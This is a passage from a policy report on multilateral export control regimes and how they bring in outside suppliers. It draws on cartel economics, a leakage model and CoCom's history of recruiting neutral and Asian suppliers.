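# Why export control regimes need every capable supplier, and how they bring new ones in

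## What export control regimes are and who belongs to them

An export control regime is an informal group of governments that agree on which sensitive goods to restrict and on common rules for selling them abroad. It aims to bring together the suppliers, the countries whose firms can make and export those goods at a useful quality. No treaty binds the members. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2019), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the commitments as purely political, with each government carrying them out through its own law.

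Four regimes operate today, covering nuclear technology; chemical and biological weapons; missiles and drones; and conventional arms, along with advanced civilian technology that has military uses. Their forerunner was CoCom, the committee through which Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. In this report, the target is the country or programme that suppliers want to keep a technology from, and an outsider is a supplier that has not accepted a regime's rules. Outsiders matter because a target refused by members can turn to them instead.

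### How the rules work on a single sale

Much of what the regimes control is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear technology, applies the term to any item that could make a major contribution to a bomb programme but also has other uses, such as industrial ones. Nobody could license all trade in such items, so each regime keeps a control list with technical thresholds, and only goods that meet the thresholds need a licence. One entry on the nuclear list covers turboexpanders, turbines that chill a gas by letting it expand. Gas companies use them for liquefaction, and so do plants that make heavy water for certain reactors. In 2025 the group lowered the range of outlet temperatures the entry covers and added helium (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

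Members must reach consensus to change a control list, revise the guidelines or admit a new member, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Brockmann, a list change usually takes two to four years. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms, a proposal to control an item is weaker if non-members can supply it. The nuclear regime has no such formal criterion, but its members do discuss how many possible suppliers an item has.

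Each member government decides for itself whether to allow a sale, without needing consensus from the others. Suppose a company orders a turboexpander for a gas plant in a country that the manufacturer's government suspects of building a nuclear bomb. The machine meets the thresholds for control, so the manufacturer applies for an export licence. Officials consider the buyer, the stated use and any intelligence they have, and they refuse. The other members of the nuclear regime receive notice of the refusal, but they have no vote on whether a licence is refused or granted.

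The buyer now tries a manufacturer in a second member country. Officials there find the notification, and under the no-undercut rule they may not approve the sale before consulting the government that refused it. Undercutting means making a sale that another supplier has refused on security grounds. The rule's only firm duty is to consult, though Brockmann takes it to commit members to refuse as well in most cases. Wassenaar's version is weaker still, since a member has to inform the government that refused but does not explicitly promise to follow its example. The buyer also cannot safely ask for a machine just short of the thresholds, because since 2004 the nuclear regime has had a catch-all rule under which members should require a licence for unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear explosive.

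So the buyer calls a manufacturer in a country outside the regime. That country's government has received no notification and has made no promise to consult. It may not even control turboexpander exports. The manufacturer ships the machine, and the two member countries lose the order.

Some countries are adherents, which promise to follow a regime's rules without joining it. For the nuclear regime, a letter to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, is enough. An adherent's officials would have required a licence for the turboexpander, but they probably would not have known about the two refusals because, as Brockmann points out, members share intelligence about procurement attempts only with each other. Adherents also have no vote, so the regime gives up little by accepting them, but the arrangement is limited.

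### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device and showed that technology for peaceful use could end up in a weapon. The group's "trigger list" covers items specially designed for nuclear use, and exporting them requires IAEA inspections, or safeguards. The group added a dual-use list in 1992. Russia and China are members, but India, which has a large nuclear industry, is not. India was still gathering support for membership in 2026, when Slovakia repeated its backing during a visit by India's prime minister, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

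The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for handling them. Ford (2022), a former head of non-proliferation policy at the US State Department, traces the group in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* to Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, made partly with ingredients bought through legitimate trade. China and Russia have never belonged. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* says their absence has made the group more efficient, but notes that both can be major suppliers of the goods on its lists. In its June 2026 statement, the Australia Group (2026) named Russia among the countries whose chemical and biological activities worried its members. The group works by consensus, so it would probably not have agreed on that text with Russia as a member.

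The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It focuses on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" to exports of complete systems of that class, never export the factories that make them, and judge components more leniently. China applied in 2004, but the members turned it down. Israel is not a member either, though it has promised to keep its export controls in line with the regime's.

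The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It has a munitions list and a much broader list of dual-use technology, from special materials and lasers to the machines that make computer chips. Russia is a member and China is not. Accounts differ on whether China ever applied. A diplomatic source in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) says it never did, whereas the Elcano Royal Institute says it joined the NSG but tried and failed to enter every other regime. China has copied items from Wassenaar's list into its own controls. It can do so because the lists are open to any country that wants them, as Molnár (2026) notes for the Wassenaar secretariat in *General Debate Statement*.

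| Regime | Began | What it controls | Members at start | Members in 2026 | Newest member | Notable producers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use goods | 7 | 48 | Serbia (2013) | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | 15 | 42 countries and the EU | India (2018) | China, Russia |
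| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones, their parts and production technology | 7 | 35 | India (2016) | China, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | 33 | 42 | India (2017) | China, Israel, Brazil |

No regime has taken in a new member since India entered the Australia Group in 2018. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions applications under review, and the next plenary is due in December 2026. The only recent additions have been adherents. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence to the Australia Group in 2025, the first countries to do so in ten years.

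### Many members, missing producers

Three of the regimes started as small groups and have grown to between nearly three and seven times their original size. The MTCR includes Iceland and Luxembourg but not China or Israel, which Brockmann names, alongside the United States, as the main exporters of military drones. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world's supply a regime covers.

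Part of the explanation is that members often were not trying to recruit producers. Ford argues that in the 1990s Western governments opened the MTCR and Wassenaar to formerly Communist countries partly in the hope that they would adopt Western habits of government. He says they kept China out because of its human rights record and its sales to "pariah" states, and hardly at all because they feared it as a rival. MTCR's *Membership* is consistent with this account. It lists a candidate's commitment to non-proliferation and its enforcement of effective controls as considerations, but not how much it manufactures. Wassenaar does require members to produce or export arms or dual-use goods, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Malta is a member, so it has evidently met that requirement. There is still a decent case for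 admitting small countries, because smugglers route goods through ports in countries that don't make them.

Membership in an export control regime brings prestige, a say over future control lists and access to shared intelligence, but it also brings restrictions on the member's exports and criticism of its past ones. Some suppliers have weighed these benefits and drawbacks and decided not to join.

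Existing members also hesitate to admit new ones, because the consensus rule gives every entrant a veto. Ford blames Russia's membership for much of the difficulty in updating the MTCR and Wassenaar. Brockmann accepts that a larger and more varied membership can slow decisions, but points out that governments with similar politics also struggle to agree on new members and new list entries because their industries compete.

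The Elcano Royal Institute classifies positions on membership by who would be admitted. Some governments want only like-minded states to belong, and accept that a parallel market may develop outside the group. Others would admit every relevant supplier regardless of its politics, as well as the ports that goods pass through. China has pressed at the United Nations for universal rules in place of supplier groups, and a resolution it sponsored in 2022 won 88 votes. The institute considers universal membership unworkable. It also has reservations about admitting all suppliers because, in its view, disputes within the group have often outweighed the gain in coverage.

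### Denial, delay and conditions

How much a missing producer matters depends on what the members want their controls to achieve, and the debate about membership often treats three different aims as one.

One aim of export controls is to deny the target an item permanently, as with the MTCR's ban on exporting missile factories. Such a ban can work only if every capable supplier keeps refusing to sell, and a single willing outsider may be enough to defeat it. Bringing the outsider in therefore matters most when the aim is permanent denial, but joining also requires the greatest sacrifice then, because the outsider must give up the sale altogether. Even full membership would not guarantee permanent denial, since Brockmann judges that export controls alone will not stop a determined state with even modest industry from eventually getting missiles or nuclear weapons.

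He argues that controls can make a programme slower and more expensive, which gives governments time to negotiate, impose sanctions or use force. The MTCR's record looks much better by this standard. The Arms Control Association credits it with slowing or stopping several programmes, including the Condor II missile, which Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned. But over the same period, Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan all fielded missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres.

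If the aim is delay, an outsider can weaken a regime without making it useless. In a hypothetical case, a target could have a working missile in one year by buying from members, in six years with an outsider's inferior parts, and in ten years alone. Even if the outsider sells freely, the members' refusal to sell delays the missile by five years. Recruiting the outsider would add four more, which the members can weigh against what it wants in return for joining. If it wants access to better technology and passes some of it on, the gain shrinks.

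The remaining aim is to allow the sale on conditions, which is how most nuclear trade works. Under the NSG's guidelines, a buyer of trigger-list items must promise peaceful use, physically protect the material and ask permission before passing anything on. A buyer without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. A supplier outside the regime undermines these conditions by offering a similar reactor with fewer of them, which draws away the customers who most dislike inspection. Such a supplier gives up relatively little by joining, because it can go on selling and loses only the advantage of laxer terms. Adherence without membership may work nearly as well, provided the supplier writes the conditions into its law.

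Members of a regime can still set different conditions on their exports. Ford cites the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The United States and Japan require their nuclear customers to adopt it, while China, Russia and South Korea do not. All five belong to the NSG, which has been unable to reach consensus on making the protocol a condition of supply. A new member accepts the conditions in force when it joins and can then block stricter ones.

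Members of the same regime can also have different aims towards a country. The Star recounts a US Senate hearing in 2000 at which William Reinsch, the American official in charge of export licensing, said that some Wassenaar members saw China as a market to serve, not a target, and wanted it to join. A government has good reason to offer China membership if it hopes to bind China to common conditions of sale, but none if it hopes to deny China the technology, because Wassenaar's reporting rules and restraints apply to sales outside the group, and China would then be inside it.

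## Why one outside supplier can undo a denial

Even a government that is sure about a target must decide whether to refuse a sale that another supplier is ready to make. If nobody controls an item, firms can win contracts by asking the buyer for fewer safeguards than their competitors do. The technology spreads, and the terms of sale get weaker as more suppliers enter the market. If one government then tightens its rules alone, its firms lose orders and the target buys the item elsewhere.

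That government also loses influence over what happens next. If it had sold a reactor, for example, it could have asked for inspections and, if the buyer broke its promises, held back fuel or spare parts. One name for this predicament is the dual dilemma. Without controls the technology spreads, but if only one country imposes them, it loses both the sale and its influence, and the technology spreads anyway. The loss of influence is probably serious for reactors, which need fuel and servicing for decades, and slight for a machine that a buyer can run for years without the manufacturer's help.

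The United States issued its October 2022 controls on semiconductors for China without a commitment from its allies to join. SWP, a German institute for foreign and security policy, judges that unilateral controls will not keep dual-use technology from China. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, likewise concludes that American controls need matching commitments from the allies that lead in the technology.

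A small model can give a sense of how much less effective a denial becomes when one supplier stays out, and what it would take to bring that supplier in, which neither judgement does.

### A worked example with five suppliers

In a hypothetical market, five countries each have one firm that makes the same machine. To keep the arithmetic simple, the machines cost nothing to make, so a firm's revenue is also its profit. The target's demand is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of machines on offer and P is the price it will pay for each. If the five firms together offer 40 machines, for example, each machine sells for 60.

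Each firm decides how many machines to offer, taking the other firms' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the others offer X machines in total, a firm that adds q machines earns q × (100 − X − q). Its earnings are largest when q is half of 100 − X, so each firm fills half of the demand the others leave. When k equal firms are selling, each offers 100/(k + 1) machines. The price is also 100/(k + 1), so each firm earns 10,000/(k + 1)², and the target gets a total of 100k/(k + 1) machines.

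| Firms still selling | Machines the target gets | Price of each | Profit of each firm still selling | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 278 | none withheld |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 625 | 75% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 67% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | no sales | 0 | 0% |

Leakage is the share of the withheld supply that the target replaces from outsiders. When one government acts alone, it withholds 16.7 machines, and the other four firms expand to replace 13.3 of them. The target gets 80 machines instead of 83. The government's own firm loses its entire profit of 278, while each competitor's profit rises from 278 to 400, which illustrates the commercial half of the dual dilemma.

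With four governments refusing, the target still gets 50 machines, because the one remaining firm triples its output. The refusals have some effect, since the target used to pay about 1,390 for 83 machines and now pays 2,500 for 50. But counting machines can make a denial look more effective than it is. If the target's weapons programme needs only 20 machines and the rest were going to civilian factories, 50 is more than enough, and the four refusals have raised the programme's cost without delaying it. The first machines usually matter most to a military buyer, and a single willing seller can provide them.

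The last outsider is the supplier the regime needs most and the most expensive to recruit. It earns 2,500, nine times what it made when all five firms were selling. That is more than the five firms together made before anyone refused to sell, so the members could not buy the outsider's cooperation with the profits they used to earn in this market and would have to offer something from elsewhere.

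Recruiting the last supplier may still be the best value. The first government to refuse gives up 278 to remove 3.3 machines from the target's supply, or about 83 per machine. The last gives up 2,500 but removes 50 machines, or 50 per machine. A regime that recruits the four easy suppliers but won't pay enough to bring in the fifth has already paid for most of the denial without getting the refusal that removes the most machines.

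All this assumes that the last outsider can make as many machines as it likes. Suppose instead that its factory can make at most 10. Before any refusals, it sells all 10 and the other four firms sell 18 each, so the target gets 82. When the four refuse, the target gets only the outsider's 10, at a price of 90 each. The leak is 10 machines instead of 50, and since the outsider was already selling those 10, it has replaced none of the withheld supply. Recruiting it would now mean making up for 900 in lost profit rather than 2,500, and the members might reasonably decide not to recruit it. But the outsider has a strong reason to enlarge its factory, because an eleventh machine would raise its profit by 79.

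### Estimating the leak

Real markets seldom have five identical firms, and members may want to know what happens if they hold back a little more than they do now. A formula for that case needs three quantities: the outsiders' share of sales, s; the elasticity of their supply, e; and the elasticity of the target's demand, d. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the outsiders raise output by e per cent and the target cuts its purchases by d per cent.

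The accounting behind the formula is standard in the economics of cartels. d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, start from the same identity: what a cartel can sell at a given price equals total demand minus what the outsiders supply at that price. If the members withhold a small amount, the price rises by some percentage r. The outsiders then increase their output by e·r per cent, which is e·s·r per cent of the whole market because they hold only the share s. The target cuts its purchases by d·r per cent. These two responses must together make up for what the members withheld:

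withheld supply = e·s·r + d·r

Leakage, L, is the part that the outsiders replace, divided by the whole. The price rise r cancels out:

L = e·s / (e·s + d)

Suppose outsiders have a tenth of the market (s = 0.1) and the target is fairly insensitive to price (d = 0.5). If the outsiders can expand easily (e = 5), leakage is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50 per cent. If they can hardly expand (e = 0.5), it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. A small market share is therefore poor evidence that an outsider is harmless. The factory in the worked example, which is limited to 10 machines, corresponds to e = 0, so the formula gives no leakage.

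The formula also shows why denial is hardest against the buyers that governments worry about most. A weapons programme will pay almost anything for a part it cannot do without, so its d is low. With d = 0.1 and the other numbers as in the first case, leakage rises from 50 to 83 per cent, because the high price hardly discourages the buyer and leads outside suppliers to sell more.

The formula describes a small cut in supply, while a denial usually aims at a complete one. If the members in these examples stopped selling altogether and both elasticities stayed the same, the target would keep about 81 per cent of its supply when e is 5 and pay roughly 50 per cent more per unit. When e is 0.5, it would keep about 32 per cent and pay roughly ten times as much. The first case also requires the outsiders to multiply their output by eight, which few manufacturers of advanced equipment could do quickly.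 The formula also predicts no leakage where no outsider is selling yet, because s is zero, even if a new producer is about to open its first factory.

The outsiders' elasticity is also bound to change over time. In the first months after a denial, an outsider can run extra shifts or sell from stock. Within a few years it can build another factory, train engineers and learn why its early machines broke down. Companies that never made the item may start making it, because the denial raises the price and removes the competitors that used to win the orders. The target's own industry has the same incentive, and it is the one supplier that no regime can recruit. If e rises from 0.5 to 5 over a decade, leakage in the example rises from 9 to 50 per cent without any change in the members' rules.

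A Wilson Center paper on American controls argues that the United States risks relying on "mirage" chokepoints, where a few firms appear to control something everybody needs but have less control than it seems. It also argues that the controls may prompt new lines of Chinese innovation. However, the members' technology also keeps improving, so an outsider that takes eight years to copy today's machine may still be a generation behind when it succeeds. Leakage of a given item tends to rise with time, but the gap between the target and the leading suppliers need not close.

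### Why a cartel is easier to hold together

A regime that withholds technology resembles a cartel that withholds oil. In both, sellers agree to hold back supply, and the sellers that stay out benefit from the agreement. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that someone who promotes a merger of competitors can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

d’Aspremont and colleagues turned this observation into two conditions. In their model, a cartel with k members sets the price so as to earn its members the most, and every outsider takes that price as given and sells as much as it finds profitable. Write m(k) for the profit of each member and o(k) for the profit of each outsider. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving:

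o(k − 1) ≤ m(k)

It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining:

m(k + 1) ≤ o(k)

The first condition can be met even though an outsider always earns more than a member in this model, because the conditions compare profits in cartels of different sizes. When a member leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price falls, so the firm may earn no more as an outsider at the lower price than it did as a member at the higher one. This leads to a proof that some stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. A cartel of one firm is internally stable, since that firm can always charge the competitive price and so cannot gain by leaving. If a second firm would profit by joining, it joins, then a third does if it would also profit, and so on. The process stops when the next firm prefers to stay out or no firms are left, and the resulting cartel is stable.

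A stable cartel may also be small. In the paper's numerical example, it has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. With five firms and profits counted in thousandths, each cartel member earns 137 and would earn 136 if it left. Each of the other two firms earns 151 and would earn 149 if it alone joined. The cartel therefore stays at three members, though each firm would earn 167 if all five belonged.

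A cartel's stability depends heavily on how its members compete. In *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements*, Gabszewicz and Zanaj report Shaffer's 1995 result that no cartel is stable when there are more than three firms and they choose quantities, with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs. The five suppliers in the worked example meet those assumptions. If they formed a cartel to raise prices, they would share the 2,500 that a single seller can earn, or 500 each. Any one of them could earn 1,111 by leaving and competing against the other four, which would still act as one seller.

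Now suppose the same five suppliers form a denial regime. Members earn nothing from the target, while a supplier that breaks ranks has the market to itself and earns 2,500. A member therefore gives up 2,500 by staying loyal, compared with 611 in the cartel. The loss is larger because a cartel sells less at a higher price and divides the proceeds among its members, whereas in a denial regime the higher price goes entirely to whoever is still selling. The members' only return is that the target goes without the item.

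Governments have some advantages over company directors who run a cartel. Most cartels are illegal, so they have to operate in secret and can't enforce their agreements in court. Export controls are law, so a government can punish its own firms for making a prohibited sale. But the government itself can still change its mind, because the commitments between members of a regime are only political.

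### What an outsider needs before it will join

If profit alone decided the matter, no government would ever join a denial regime. A supplier joins when the other things it gets are worth more than the sales it gives up:

security gain + side payments + penalties avoided > forgone profit

Side payments are benefits unrelated to the denial, such as easier access to the members' own technology. The penalties may be sanctions or the loss of a customer that matters more than the target. *New Challenges to International Security Regimes* (Nikonov 2003), a dissertation on how well the regimes perform, lists similar motives. Nikonov finds that, in theories that treat states as calculating their interests, governments cooperate to improve their security, to avoid sanctions, to gain economically, and because a standing arrangement makes cooperation easier. He adds that many countries that joined after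 the Cold War did so for side payments, in the form of promised high-technology trade with other members, and for the prestige of belonging to an exclusive group.

The security gain in the condition covers only the difference that the supplier's own refusal makes, valued by how much that supplier fears the target. In the worked example, suppose that each of the five governments values keeping one machine from the target at 60. The first government to refuse keeps 3.3 machines from the target. It gains 200 and loses 278, so it does better to keep selling. The second, third and fourth would also lose more than they gained by refusing. Once four have refused, the fifth government's refusal keeps 50 machines from the target. It gains 3,000 and loses 2,500, so it joins without a side payment.

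Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which all five governments sell and one in which all five refuse, because in either case no government wants to be the first to change. All five much prefer the second, in which each gives up 278 of its original profit and gains 5,000 in security. They cannot get there one at a time, because each of the first four to refuse would lose by doing so. They have to stop selling together, or promise to refuse if the others do.

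This fits one account of the regimes' origins, which treats them as cartels organised by a leading state. The leader, usually the United States, already has the strictest controls and so has the most to gain if others adopt them. It starts with the smallest group of suppliers that can make a difference, because fewer governments can agree more easily, and later brings in secondary and emerging suppliers. Governments put up with the problem until a shock, such as a weapons test or the discovery of a secret programme, reveals how much has leaked through trade. After a burst of activity, they neglect the regime until the next shock. In the model, a shock raises the value that governments place on each machine withheld. If that value rose from 60 to 90, refusing would be worthwhile even for a government acting alone.

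The history partly supports this account. The nuclear and missile regimes both started small, and the nuclear and chemical regimes each followed a shock of this kind. The nuclear group fell into disuse after the late 1970s and revived only in 1991–93. The Wassenaar Arrangement fits much less well. It opened with about twice as many members as CoCom and followed the end of a conflict rather than a leak. The theory also explains more about when governments create or revise a regime than about whether the regime works.

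#### Suppliers that do not share the fear

In reality, five governments would not all have the same fears. Suppose four of them value each withheld machine at 60 and the last outsider values it at 10. The outsider's security gain from refusing is 500, so it needs another 2,000 in side payments and avoided penalties. The four members would each gain 3,000 if it joined, or 12,000 in total, so they could easily afford what it wants, but each would rather the others paid. In practice, a leading state often has to bear most of the cost, which gives it a large say in whom the regime recruits.

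An outsider can also improve its bargaining position by waiting. Each supplier that joins before it raises the profit it earns from the target, from 278 at the start to 2,500 at the end, so it can demand more compensation. Members can limit this by recruiting several suppliers at once. They also need to offer lasting benefits, because a supplier that joins gives up profit every year. A supplier that receives a single large reward can keep it and go back to selling, but one that depends on the members' technology would lose access to it.

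Money spent on recruiting suppliers could instead go toward reducing the target's demand. Nikonov recommends that suppliers do more to address the security concerns that lead countries to seek such weapons. The model partly supports this. If the target's demand fell by half, to P = 50 − Q, the last outsider's profit would drop from 2,500 to 625, because it would sell half as many machines at half the price. Persuading it to stop would then cost a quarter as much, though the governments most determined to get a weapon are also the hardest to reassure.

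A government can meet the joining condition and still fail to enforce export controls. Nikonov points out that some new members lacked the money and staff to run them, and that corrupt officials in some countries colluded with the firms they were supposed to restrain. Even a capable state could have conflicting interests. Russia was a member of the nuclear and missile regimes when he wrote, but its defence industry had unpaid wages and little investment, and the government could not easily afford to turn customers away. For such a country, the revenue from a forbidden sale may exceed the cost of any likely sanction, in which case the condition holds for joining but not for complying. In the model, leakage falls when a supplier refuses to sell, so adding a member reduces leakage only if that member refuses forbidden sales.

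The condition takes a supplier's fears and interests as fixed. Theories that emphasise norms are more hopeful, holding that belonging to a group can change what a state wants. Officials who spend years discussing proliferation with their counterparts might come to value each withheld machine at 40 rather than 10. Nikonov's puzzle is that concern about performance remained even as membership grew, which suggests that such changes were slow or did not go far enough. A change in what a government wants is hard to distinguish from fear of sanctions, because either may lead it to refuse the same sale.

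### When an outsider can be left outside

Members do not need every producer, and each new member makes agreement harder because decisions require consensus. The case for leaving an outsider alone is clearest when it can make only a few machines and is unlikely to make more, like the firm limited to 10 machines. That firm's profit is 900, or 90 for each machine that recruiting it would remove, compared with 50 for the outsider with no such limit. The members might do better to watch for signs that the firm is building capacity, such as large orders for machine tools, and approach it before it has a big business to lose.

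Inferior goods can also make an outsider harmless, but only if the target cannot make up for poor quality by buying more. Suppose the outsider's machine does half the work of a member's machine. If it costs nothing to make, the outsider sells 100, which do the work of 50 good ones. If each costs 40 to make, the same amount of work becomes far more expensive, and the outsider sells only 20, which do the work of 10 good ones. For some items, buying more does not help at all, because a hundred machines that cannot work to the tolerance a part requires will not produce one usable part. Officials therefore need to know what the target would use an outsider's goods for before dismissing them as inferior.

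The remaining case is an outsider that depends on a component only the members make. The members can limit its output without its consent by withholding the component. They may also use extraterritorial controls, by which one country restricts exports by firms in another because the goods contain the first country's technology or were made with it. A government that controls such a component can enforce a denial almost alone, whereas it would achieve next to nothing alone in the worked example, where any supplier can provide the whole machine.

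Much of the optimism about controls on China rests on this kind of dependence. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's argument that American control over key points in technology and finance amounts to an "underground empire" that can cut off adversaries. On that view, the controls are powerful because China needs imported semiconductor technology and the United States and its allies have influence over the supply chain. The article examines whether the controls are as powerful as their advocates claim.

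Economic theory gives some support for including the suppliers of critical parts in a regime along with the makers of the machines. Gabszewicz and Zanaj study agreements between firms that make a finished product and firms that make its inputs. Members stop selling inputs to outsiders and share their profits so that none would do better by leaving. With linear demand and constant costs, an agreement that includes every firm at both levels is always stable, even in markets where an agreement among only the makers of the finished product would not be. The parallel with export controls is loose, because a denial regime has no joint profits to share. The case for including parts suppliers is stronger if members can offer one another steady trade in return.

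Members can put pressure on an outside supplier that depends on their components by withholding them. This works only while no one else can make the component, and every government whose firms can make it has to withhold it. An outsider that is cut off has reason to develop a replacement or buy from a new producer. The leakage formula then applies to the component market, with its own s and an e that grows over time. Withholding components may also make the outsider less willing to join later. That risk is small if the supplier has no realistic way to replace the component. If it has strong engineers and a large home market, members may do better to offer terms while it still needs what they sell.

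## CoCom and the neutral and newly industrialised suppliers

When CoCom began, the United States could afford to pay for cooperation. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, credits this leverage with creating CoCom and holding it together in its early years. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. No country ever lost aid under the Act, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

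CoCom started work in January 1950 with seven member governments, and eight more, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the membership to 17. The group disbanded in 1994. All the members except Japan and Australia belonged to NATO, so they came closer than most groups of suppliers to sharing a fear of the countries the controls targeted.

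### A veto over every exception

CoCom had three control lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958, as tensions eased and European governments pressed for more trade. For most of the 1960s and 1970s it was near 150.

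Unlike today's regimes, CoCom gave every member a say in the others' sales. A French company with a Soviet buyer for an embargoed computer, for example, would apply to its own government. If officials supported the sale, they asked CoCom for an exception at one of its weekly meetings in Paris. A single objection was enough to stop the sale. In 1977, members considered 1,087 requests and turned down only 31, of which the United States had objected to 30. A government could still declare a national interest and sell anyway, which by an American official's count had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments simply didn't submit awkward cases to the committee.

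The veto also made it hard to remove items from the lists. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, argued that adding an item should require unanimity but removing one should not. One member's objection could force the others to keep a control they no longer believed in, and they might then enforce it half-heartedly.

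### Decontrol the item or bring in the supplier

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* identified Sweden and Switzerland as major alternative sources of some of the goods on CoCom's lists. Both cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably. They wanted to avoid sales that would cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members, but were reluctant to formalise their cooperation. Neutrality was the main obstacle. Austrian officials told a National Academies delegation touring Europe in 1986 that a neutral country could not politically accept CoCom's lists as a whole. *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which records the tour, adds that Moscow was criticising Sweden for "catering" to the United States.

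American law had been moving towards a test for such cases. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, an act of 1969 required the government to justify to Congress any continued control on goods that potential enemies could buy outside the United States. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as amended, a good had "foreign availability" if foreign sources could supply enough of it, at comparable quality, to make an American licence requirement ineffective. The Commerce Department investigated availability in response to industry claims or on its own initiative. If it found that a good was available, the government might decontrol it unless the foreign supplier agreed to control it too.

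The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) argued that CoCom as a whole faced the same choice. As newly industrialising countries learned to make listed goods, its members had to either decontrol everything outsiders could make or bring those outsiders into the control system.

The legal test covered the quantity and quality of foreign supply, two of the things that determine how much an outsider matters, but it considered only what buyers could get now, not what a new factory might offer in three years. It also depended on officials finding out about sales that the seller had reason to hide. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then asked CoCom for an exception because similar presses were available from France.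 Investigators found that the French had exported theirs without consulting CoCom, but France never admitted to the sales, so CoCom rejected the American request. The Soviet Union got its presses and Cyril Bath lost the order, even though the competing supplier was from a CoCom member country.

It made sense to decontrol goods that were already widely available. In every Asian country on its 1986 tour, the National Academies delegation found computers and microelectronics on open sale that were at least as sophisticated as those in the less sensitive part of CoCom's list. By then, CoCom had settled a ten-year argument by decontrolling lower-level computers.

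More advanced goods were harder to give up, and the newly industrialised countries were catching up in making them. South Korean companies were already producing some controlled items in volume, including high-density memory chips, but their government controlled only military exports. The delegation judged that direct sales to the Soviet bloc of dual-use goods made in the Asian countries it visited were still a minimal problem, but it worried about what those countries would soon be able to make.

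It was a good time to approach South Korea, which had almost no direct trade with the Soviet Union to lose and feared that sensitive technology would reach North Korea. Some evidence suggested that it might even join CoCom for the prestige of being recognised as a developed country. Singapore made few advanced goods of its own, but about 400 ships a month passed through its port, a tenth of them from the Soviet bloc. Officials there said they had a system for tracking sensitive imports, but the delegation found no sign that it worked.

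### The five elements and what they earned

CoCom's answer was a programme called the Third Country Initiative and later Third Country Cooperation. A subcommittee reviewed the policies of some 20 outside countries and grouped them by their attitude to CoCom and the quality of their controls. The members then divided up the countries to approach. CoCom asked each to adopt five elements:

1. **Import paperwork.** When a local firm orders a controlled computer from a CoCom country, its government issues a certificate for the import and later verifies that the computer has arrived.
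2. **Control of re-exports.** The firm needs its government's permission to sell the computer abroad.
3. **Control of local products.** The same government licenses exports of comparable computers made by its own industry.
4. **Checks on buyers.** It helps the supplying country to investigate the firm before the sale and to inspect the computer afterwards.
5. **Enforcement.** It helps to catch smugglers, including those who use its ports and free-trade zones.

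Only the control of local products treated a country as a supplier. The other measures stopped it from becoming a route for goods made in CoCom countries, and outsiders found these easier to accept. Under a policy adopted at the end of 1984, Austria applied the country of origin's restrictions to each shipment. In 1982, Sweden began issuing end-use certificates for sensitive American computers and inspecting the buyers every 12 months. But the National Academies found in 1987 that the European neutrals' agreements left their own products uncontrolled in most cases.

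The United States rewarded countries whose controls were comparable to CoCom's. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act required it to treat them much as it treated CoCom members. American officials granted nine licensing benefits in stages as a country made progress on the five elements. Some were modest, such as a promise to decide on licence applications within 15 days, or 30 if officials needed more time. Others let companies ship whole classes of goods without applying for each sale, or resell American goods to CoCom countries without American approval.

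Washington could withdraw these benefits if a country broke its promises. But the National Academies thought only five of the nine had significant value by 1991, and one of those, licence-free trade within CoCom, was not yet available to any outsider.

| Country | First benefit | Latest benefit by December 1990 | Benefits received, of nine | Benefits of significant value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
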